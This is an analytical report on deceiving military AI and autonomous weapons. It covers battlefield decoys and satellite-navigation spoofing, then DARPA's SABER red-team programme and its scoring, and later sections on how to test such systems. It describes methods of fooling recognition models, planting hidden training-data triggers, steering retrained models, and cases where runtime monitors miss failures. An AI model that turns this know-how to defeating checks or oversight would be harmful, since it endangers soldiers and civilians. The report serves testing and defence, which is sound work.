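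The dummies' purpose is less certain, and the footage alone can't settle it. Analysts at Exilenova+, the Telegram channel that Militarnyi cites for the footage, thought they were probably meant to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. But Ukrainian drone operators had been attacking real fire teams since at least May, so the dummies could equally have been meant to draw attacks from drones flown by human pilots. They might also have been meant to make a road look better defended than it was.

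Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy rocket launcher that was clearly meant to fool people. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published on 2 December 2026, gives the brigade's account of the trick. After a Russian weapon fires, Ukrainian drone operators search the area for it. The Russians leave a dummy in view and hide the real launcher nearby, hoping the operators will stop searching once they find the dummy. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described a similar case in which the Russians camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the one that had been firing, and hid the working tank better in a separate shelter.

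The predictable behaviour here is the human habit of ending a search at the first plausible answer. Software that attacks the first object to pass its threshold would behave the same way. Ranking every object in the area before choosing might avoid this, but it would take longer, and the real launcher could leave in the meantime.

The brigade could report only the dummies its operators eventually recognised, so these cases show that dummies are used but not how often they work.

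Trade records give the best indication of scale. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported about 110 million euros' worth of aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and other military equipment, mostly from China. Import Genius, a trade-data company, concluded from the customs code that these were inflatable copies. Brüggmann reports that the newer ones imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles as well as their shape. Imitating heat would help against a thermal sensor, which striped paint may not affect. The customs code is good evidence of what Russia bought, but not of how many copies reached the front or how many munitions Ukraine used on them.

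Ukraine uses dummies too. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes a drone unit near Kherson that sees several apparent targets on its screen but knows that only two are real. According to the article, small signs that occur together reveal real positions, such as footpaths, the heat of a generator and drones taking off. The unit leaves the dummies for new recruits to attack later as practice, usually with captured drones. A recruit whose drone is running low on battery after an unsuccessful search may attack a dummy, since the drone would be lost anyway.

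The newspaper has an obvious interest in presenting Russian operators as hard to fool, and it names the unit's commander only by his call sign. Its account is still useful because, if troops sometimes destroy dummies for practice, the number of wrecked dummies overstates how many munitions the dummies diverted from real targets.

The signs it lists also suggest that a recognition model may miss evidence that appears only over time. An operator who has watched a position for days can notice that nobody ever walks to it. A model that scores one image at a time has only the object's appearance, which is where the makers of a dummy have put most of their effort.

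### Decoy drones and the cost of shooting them down

Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its long-range attacks on Ukraine since 2024. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that the Gerbera and the Parodiya look enough like armed Shahed drones on radar that defenders treat them as threats. Édouard Maurin worked in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, in the east of the country, and now runs a company that develops decoys. He cites media reports that half the drones Russia launched were decoys, but the headline of a Ukrainian article he links to gives about 40 percent.

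Whether a decoy pays off depends on what the defenders use against it. Maurin estimates that a decoy costs less than $10,000, a Western surface-to-air missile several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and the Ukrainian Sting, a small drone that intercepts other drones, $2,500. The table assumes that a decoy costs the full $10,000 and takes one shot to destroy.

| Defender's weapon | Price | Defender's cost for each dollar spent on the decoy |
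|---|---|---|
| Expensive missile | $3,000,000 | $300 |
| Cheaper missile | $500,000 | $50 |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | $0.25 |

A decoy that draws a missile costs the attacker far less than the missile costs the defenders. Against Sting interceptors, the attacker spends less only if the defenders need more than four attempts on average to down the decoy. If each Sting has a 50 percent chance of success, they need two on average and spend $5,000, half the price of the decoy. At a 25 percent chance, they need four and the costs are equal. A cheaper decoy would break even at fewer attempts, and a full comparison would also include the crews and radars that guide the interceptors.

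Defenders may be right to fire an expensive missile even when they know many of the targets are decoys. Suppose half the incoming drones are armed and each armed one would cause $2 million of damage. Shooting down an unidentified drone then prevents $1 million of damage on average, which justifies a $500,000 missile but not a $3 million one. An army that also wants to save lives would spend more per drone.

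A shortage of missiles may matter more than their price. If 50 armed drones attack a city whose defenders have 60 missiles, and each missile destroys one drone, none gets through. If the attacker adds 50 decoys that the defenders can't tell from armed drones, the missiles destroy 30 armed drones on average and 20 reach the city. The decoys cost at most $500,000. If an armed drone costs five times as much as a decoy, the same money would buy only ten more armed drones, and the missiles would stop all 60.

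Cheap interceptors change this result too. Defenders could shoot down all the drones with 100 of them for $250,000, if none missed. Half of that would be spent on decoys that had cost the attacker up to four times as much. A countermeasure can therefore become unprofitable even if defenders never learn to recognise it. Maurin thinks this lopsided exchange explains why Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors. Ukraine has also built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to use up Russian air-defence weapons.

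In these attacks, decoys deceive radars and their crews, and people usually decide whether to fire. An automatic gun or missile system that couldn't tell decoy drones from armed ones would face the same costs but might run out of ammunition sooner, because nobody would be there to decide that a suspicious target could wait.

### Drones with the wrong position

Russia's long-range strike drones fly to coordinates that people enter before launch. Because a person chooses the target, they aren't autonomous weapons, but they show what can happen when a weapon relies on satellite navigation. Ukrainian officials have said their forces send false satellite signals to divert such drones. On the night of 25–26 November 2024, the Ukrainian air force counted 188 attacking drones. It reported that it lost track of about half, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five flew towards Belarus.

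Belarus is an ally of Russia, so false or missing navigation signals are a likely reason for a drone to end up there, although a planned detour or a mechanical fault is also possible. The larger figure is much weaker evidence of spoofing. A drone may disappear from the defenders' radar because false signals misled it, jamming left it without a position, or it crashed. Some of the missing drones may have been decoys that ran out of fuel. A diverted drone can still explode where it lands, so defenders who send it away from a power station may put a village at risk.

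In 2016, people near the Kremlin found that their phones sometimes showed them at Vnukovo airport, some 30 kilometres away. Civilian drones nearby reportedly behaved as if they were at an airport too. Manufacturers often programme these drones not to fly near airports, so a drone that wrongly locates itself at one may land or fail to take off.

The usual explanation is that Russian security services were sending false signals to keep drones away from the Kremlin. This is an inference, but the choice of an airport as the false position supports it, because a random position would disrupt phone navigation without triggering the drones' airport rule. The evidence from phones is stronger than the evidence from drones because many more people could check it independently.

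If the explanation is right, whoever sent the signals only had to fake a position that would trigger a response the makers had already programmed. They didn't have to steer any drone, which had proved difficult in the Texas experiments. Every drone with the same rule would respond, while a drone without it would just have the wrong location. A weapon with forbidden zones in its software has a similar rule.

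### The case for deceiving the whole chain

Maurin argues that armies should now aim decoys at "the entire automated chain of sensing, classification, and decision" and the speed at which it produces decisions, not only at a commander or a missile. Troops can no longer move unseen on a battlefield full of drones, so he wants them to surround real movements with false ones. He would coordinate these deceptions from small units up to a corps so that they support one another.

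His own example involved no automation. On the night of 5 January 2025, Ukrainian commanders at Pokrovsk didn't know who held a trench that their men were due to occupy the next day. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker to check the trench, along with a third, unarmed person who was apparently a prisoner. The Russians' response revealed that they held the position.

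The call cost nothing and produced information that may have saved lives. It worked because Maurin could predict how soldiers would respond to a particular message. It is good evidence that deception can expose an enemy's position, as the Israeli drones exposed Syrian radars in 1982, but it provides little evidence about recognition software. Maurin acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and that not every targeting chain is automated. His company would benefit if armies accepted the proposal, so this admission is more credible than the rest of his case.

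He proposes two tests of whether a deception is worthwhile. The first is whether the enemy spends more on engaging a decoy than the decoy cost, and the second is whether the deception gives friendly troops more freedom to act. A $10,000 dummy that draws a $500 drone away from a road for ten minutes fails the first test but may pass the second by letting a convoy through.

Maurin hypothesizes that a new decoy works best when the enemy first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. A decoy would therefore lose effectiveness over time, as a paint scheme does. He also hypothesizes that a decoy that fools nobody still helps, by using up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before they reject it.

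The part about attention is more convincing than the part about the classifier. A drone's detector processes every camera frame, with or without dummies in it, so a few more dummies add little to its work. But the people who check its detections can fall behind. Suppose a team can check 300 detections an hour and normally receives 200, all of them real. If dummies add another 300, the team receives 500 and leaves 200 unchecked every hour. If it checks them in random order, 40 percent of the real targets have to wait, and some will have moved by the time anyone looks.

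An army facing this delay could add more people to check targets. It could raise the software's threshold for flagging targets, which would remove some dummies from the queue but also some real targets. Or it could let the software attack without waiting for a human check. That would end the delay, but it would also remove the person most likely to notice that a soldier beside the road never moves and may be a dummy.

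## Test practice: what red teams examine and what they should cover

Neither side in Ukraine has published the hit rates that would show whether its tricks work. But an army can collect such figures by attacking its own weapons under controlled conditions, and US rules already call for tests of this general kind. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, quotes the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires the Pentagon's head of operational testing to evaluate whether weapons have met test standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The directive also calls for weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. It doesn't specify how many attacks testers should try or what result would be good enough.

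### DARPA's SABER programme

In March 2025 DARPA announced SABER, a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages it, called the operational security risks of such systems "unknown" in a set of slides for possible contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). He wrote that the Department of Defense had no suitable test grounds, no adequate tools and no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

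Bastian was arguing for a new programme and cited no survey to support the claim. The claim fits the published experiments with printed patterns, none of which used a model from an actual weapon. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argued that researchers usually had full access to the model and complete control over its input, so their results set an upper limit on how well these attacks might work in battle. That is reasonable for the methods they tested, but an enemy might have a simpler trick that nobody tried in a laboratory.

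SABER has three groups of participants. Contractors develop attack methods and combine them into a toolkit. Blue teams, the defenders, supply existing vehicles and drones. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects. The government team and the contractors together form the red team.

In the first exercise, a driverless ground vehicle crosses difficult terrain to reach a goal while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions while the red team tries to make them fail. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of one week each. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which provides a baseline, and adds the contractors' new tools in the other three.

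This design should show whether the red team improves, but not exactly why. By the fourth experiment, the team will have better tools and will have spent months studying the same vehicle. A second red team that had the same practice but kept the old tools would help separate the two effects.

The plan covers 24 months, with four for preparation, nine for each exercise and two for writing up the results. DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the known contracts came later. In February 2026, BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026) and Lockheed Martin won one for $4.7 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4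 million contract in May.

HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists Lockheed Martin's contract as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the 24 months began on 1 February 2026, the ground exercise started in June 2026 and the red team should have finished three of its four experiments by the end of November. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. No results seem to be public yet.

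### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA scores its red team with a single number, *R*:

*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 10 under attack, *P* is 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and money that the red team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the setting. *R* is higher when the attack does more damage or takes less time or money.

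DARPA wants *R* to rise above the baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. The table gives invented examples in which all three weights are equal.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| More damage for the same time and cost | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Same damage for half the time and cost | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
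| No attack at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The third attack reaches the 40 percent target without slowing the vehicle any more than the baseline attack did. That is progress for a red team, because an enemy is more likely to use an attack that takes less time and fewer resources. But the rise in *R* alone doesn't show whether the attacks became more damaging or just needed fewer resources.

In the last row, where the weights are equal, doing nothing scores higher than an attack that halves the vehicle's speed, because doing nothing is free. DARPA can avoid this by giving performance more weight. If *w*₁ is 0.8 and the other two weights are 0.1 each, the baseline attack scores 2.1 and doing nothing scores 1.25. DARPA planned to choose the scaling after the baseline experiment and may use different weights for the drone, so scores from the two exercises may not be comparable.

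Bastian's slides also call 1/*R* "a proxy measure for operational security risk", which seems backwards. When the red team lowers *P* from 0.5 to 0.3, *R* rises from 2.5 to 3.0 and 1/*R* falls from 0.40 to 0.33. If 1/*R* measured risk, the vehicle would have become safer because the red team had become better at attacking it. It would make more sense as a rough measure of security. In the call for proposals, DARPA told contractors to maximise *R* and did not interpret 1/*R* this way, so the line on the slide may be a mistake. Anyone who uses a published SABER score to judge risk should check whether a higher score means more risk or less.

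### Marines in a cardboard box

A story in Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* shows why the choice of attackers matters. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. To provide training data, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to touch the robot carrying the system without being detected.

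All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

A scripted test would probably have had people walk towards the robot, and the system might have passed because it had learned to recognise walking people. Root gave the Marines a goal and let them choose how to reach it. They didn't need to know anything about the software, and their methods cost almost nothing, unlike the printed patches that failed in RAND's desert test. But they had an advantage that an enemy would usually lack, because they had supplied the training data themselves and had a good idea of what was missing from it.

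The story is one official's recollection of a single day, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate. Even a system with a 31 percent chance of spotting each Marine would miss all eight about 5 percent of the time, and the result is even weaker evidence because some of them moved in pairs. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test didn't represent what AI could do in 2023. Developers could easily have added somersaults and boxes to the training data afterwards. The story is better evidence about testing, because six days of planned data collection had not revealed what the Marines discovered in one day.

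### The whole system and all its sensors

Bastian complained to SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" (SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). SABER's red team may also interfere with the terrain, the sensors, the retraining data and the software that delivers the model to the vehicle. The call for proposals promised no passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA's later *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) added that the agency would try several levels of access, including white-box and black-box. Comparing these levels could show how much secrecy protects a model in the field. RAND measured that protection only with small digital pictures.

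The red team is not allowed to hack the steering directly, because DARPA wants to study only attacks that work through the AI. The National Academies committee thought that ordinary attacks on software and networks might be a larger risk than attacks through the AI. The Pentagon has established tests for ordinary attacks, but somebody has to combine those results with the red team's, because an enemy would choose whichever route was easier.

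Planning software needs testing too, since a vehicle can identify a cardboard box correctly and still refuse to drive past it. Bastian's slides concentrate on attacks against perception, but when a potential contractor asked DARPA about attacks that disable the system while leaving the AI's output correct, the agency accepted them as long as they had the intended effect.

SABER is also well suited to testing sensor fusion. RAND recommended combining sensors but tested each kind separately. DARPA's ground vehicle will probably have a camera, a thermal imager, satellite navigation, lidar and radar, and the agency has told the red team to consider several of them at once. The red team could attack five sensors in 31 combinations, from any single sensor to all five, so a week-long experiment can cover only some of them. The most informative tests would make two sensors give conflicting readings,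 which would reveal the rule the vehicle uses to choose between them. The drone will probably have only a camera and perhaps a thermal imager, so testing it will reveal little about larger combinations.

### Wrong targets, aborted missions and harm to people

The main measure for SABER's drone is how often it completes its mission, so very different failures count equally. Suppose three drones each fly 100 strike missions under attack and complete 50. When they fail, the first returns with its munition, the second hits decoys and the third hits friendly trucks. If all three complete the same number of missions without interference, they have the same *P*, but a commander might accept the first and would ground the third.

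A red team should count false positives and false negatives separately. RAND looked only at false negatives. SABER may test both, since an illustration in Bastian's slides includes a decoy as well as a camouflaged target, but its published score doesn't distinguish between them. The National Academies committee noted that the right balance between the two depends on the task. A system that selects targets for attack may need to avoid false positives even if it misses more real targets, while a surveillance system may need the opposite.

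The number of dummies on the test range also matters, because even a weapon with an accurate classifier wastes more of its attacks as the number of dummies grows. A test with only a few would make the weapon look much more effective than it would be against an enemy who used many.

Current tests cover fallback behaviour only partly. Testers can check the directive's rule for unfinished engagements by letting the time limit expire, but they should also check what happens when two problems occur together. For example, a weapon whose fallback is to consult its operator can't do so if jamming has cut the link. SABER's drone exercise comes close to this case. Bastian's slides describe an attacker who first removes human control electronically and then misleads the software that takes over. But a drone that safely gives up and one that crashes both count as failed missions. The red team should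 also record how often it can trigger each fallback, how much effort that takes and where the weapon ends up.

Harm to civilians and friendly troops is the largest gap in SABER's published measures. The directive's tests are meant to reduce failures that lead to attacks on the wrong people or objects. SABER's ground exercise measures speed, so an attack that hid pedestrians from the vehicle might leave its score unchanged, because the vehicle would not slow down for people it failed to detect. The drone's success rate would fall by only half a percentage point if it attacked friendly troops once in 200 missions. Senator Gallego warned that adversaries might provoke this kind of incident.

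DARPA may record attacks on civilians or friendly vehicles without including them in the score. A red team could place dummies representing both in the scene, use no live munitions, and make it a separate goal to get the system to attack one. Testers should count these attacks separately, because averaging them with mission success would hide them. They should still be cautious in interpreting a test with no such attacks, because a week of flying may not provide the roughly 300 missions needed to rule out a rate as high as 1 percent.

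### Opponents who learn and weapons that fail together

The directive's reference to adaptive adversaries implies more than one round of testing. Each SABER exercise has four rounds, and the red team will use what it learns in each to prepare for the next. DARPA will share feedback with the defenders, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope, and the agency ruled out any "back-and-forth" between the two sides. SABER can therefore show how quickly an attacker improves, but it isn't designed to test whether repairs work.

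Testing whether a repaired weapon resists new attacks is at least as important as checking that it resists the old one. The National Academies committee found that defences trained on known attacks are "not effective for novel attacks", and the Go experiments support this. A developer who fixes a weakness and then repeats the old attack will usually see it fail, even if the weapon is still vulnerable to others. A better test gives the repaired weapon to people who are free to look for new attacks, preferably people who didn't work on the first one. No public programme seems to require such a test for weapons.

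Bringing in a new red team after every update would be expensive. Testers could instead rerun all known attacks automatically after each software change and bring in a new team only after larger changes, such as a new sensor or a model trained on new data.

SABER also gives little attention to shared failure. DARPA told contractors to assume that its vehicles and drones would operate independently, although it did not rule out experiments with swarms. Even without a swarm, a red team can test for shared failure by taking a trick that works on one drone and trying it on others. If the trick works on every copy with the same software but on none with a different model, an army that owns both kinds knows how much of its force the trick could disable. Scharre wanted militaries to work out the combined damage from such a failure, but SABER's score does not include it.

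The test report should also show when failures occurred, not only the average failure rate. If 20 drones all fail on the same foggy morning, an enemy with a smoke generator may be able to cause the same failure.

### The people supervising the weapon

Attacks can work by changing what operators do. Patriot crews trusted their system too much in 2003. Zhang and colleagues note that an enemy can cause the opposite failure by setting off so many false alarms that analysts are forced to ignore the AI. The weapon would then be useless even though its software still found most targets.

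The National Academies committee found that the impact of attacks on people and AI working together "has not been well understood". SABER addresses this to some extent, since DARPA said it would judge attacks partly by how they affect the decisions of a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can step in. DARPA hasn't published a way to measure this effect, and *R* has no separate term for it.

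A useful test would measure how often operators stopped a bad engagement, how often they stopped a good one and how long they took, both with and without an attack in progress. It should last long enough for them to get bored, because operators who know a red team is coming will watch the screen more closely than they would in the third week of a quiet deployment. The same test could show whether skilled handlers, whom some researchers recommend based on experience with war elephants, catch more errors than ordinary crews.

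### What a red team doesn't think of

A red team tends to look for weaknesses it can imagine, so it can miss others. An enemy who tampers with training data, for example, can plant a hidden trigger that makes the model fail only when a certain pattern appears. The National Academies committee considered it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

Testers can reduce the problem by using different kinds of people and programs to search for weaknesses. The Marines weren't AI specialists. The program that tested driving software found nine flaws by trying large numbers of arrangements, and the programs that beat KataGo found a weakness that years of strong human play had not exposed. DARPA hopes that SABER will eventually produce software that recommends attacks for a given system. That could save time, but a tool that chooses from a library of known methods may lead red teams to try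 the same attacks and miss the same weaknesses.

Two red teams that work separately can also provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose the first finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, which suggests that it finds about half of all the weaknesses. Its ten would then be half of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. The true number missed is probably higher, because some weaknesses are hard for any team to find and people with similar training overlook similar things. The estimate is still more informative than a list of weaknesses with no indication of how complete it is.

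The National Academies committee recommended handling the weaknesses that remain with software that monitors the model while it runs and responds if its performance drops. Testers can plant their own trigger to make the model fail, then check whether the monitor reacts. They only need to produce a failure similar to the one an enemy would cause, not guess the enemy's trigger. This approach works less well when the failure looks normal, as when a drone confidently attacks a dummy.

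### Secret results and leaks

Even if SABER succeeds, outsiders may learn little from it. Participants in its exercises need a Secret clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. This secrecy is reasonable because a report on how to defeat a weapon is just as useful to an enemy. Since copies of the weapon are identical, one leaked method could work against all of them until developers fix the flaw. SABER's toolkit would be especially valuable to steal because it will contain methods that have already worked in the field.

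Secrecy also has disadvantages. Developers of other weapons may repeat mistakes they were never told about, and legislators and allies can't judge whether a system is ready. An agency can more easily overlook bad results when its tests are secret. Secret tests also add nothing to the public record on these weapons, which already consists largely of claims by interested parties.

DARPA could publish how many attacks it tried, how many worked at each level of access and how many still worked after a repair. This would carry much less risk than describing the attacks. An enemy could still use the figures to estimate how much effort an attack was worth, but outsiders could also see whether the risks were still "unknown". DARPA could share the details with other cleared developers straight away.

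A leaked report does more harm the longer the weakness it describes lasts. The report soon loses most of its value to an enemy if developers can fix the weakness in a week, but it could stay useful for years if the fix needs a new sensor.

### How fast an army can repair a weapon

If no test can find everything, an army might do better to spend its money on noticing failures and fixing them quickly. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view, citing the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which the advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and issue a new one. They expect the kind of attack they studied to work only once if the defender discovers it, because developers can easily train a model on that example.

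Their timetable for AI systems has three stages.

| Stage | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable |
| Developing a software fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Installing new software | Hours |
| Training people in new tactics | Weeks |

The last two rows both belong to the final stage, and a repair may need one or both. A fix that relies on operators, such as teaching them to distrust a certain kind of detection, would take much longer to put in place than a new model.

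Noticing the attack may be the slowest step in countering it. Suppose a disguised truck fools drones on five flights a day, and analysts review a random 1 percent of flights by hand. If they always recognise the truck when they see it, they will need 20 days on average to discover the trick. If developing a fix takes another ten days, the weakness lasts a month. Doubling the share of flights reviewed would save ten days, twice as many as halving the development time. This assumes that the drones send back video, which a munition operating without a link can't do.

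False positives should usually be discovered sooner than false negatives, because a destroyed decoy leaves wreckage, whereas an unnoticed truck leaves no evidence. Zhang and colleagues add that decoys give the defender examples for retraining.

The directive calls for tests of how quickly developers can reprogram a weapon, but no public programme seems to measure the whole process from the first successful attack to a working repair. SABER's *T* measures the attacker's time, not the defender's, though the programme also plans to test how stealthy attacks are, which affects how soon users notice them. A fuller exercise would begin an attack without telling the weapon's users, record when they noticed it, stopped using the weapon and received a fixed version, and then let the red team try again.

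Fast repair can't replace earlier testing, though, because it starts only after an attack has succeeded. If that attack leads to a strike on friendly troops or a school, a new model a week later can't undo the harm. If every copy shares the weakness, the most damage may come on the first day. Peacetime testing also makes repair faster, because developers who have practised on their own red team's tricks already have the images, tools and people they need.

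Quick repairs also carry risks. The National Academies committee warned that an enemy can steer a model retrained on battlefield data, because the enemy helps create that data. For instance, it might paint stripes on its trucks for a month so that the model learns to rely on the stripes, then remove them. The directive requires developers to retest software after changing it, which protects against such surprises but makes repairs slower. An army that skips the retest may fix one weakness quickly but introduce another in every weapon that receives the update.
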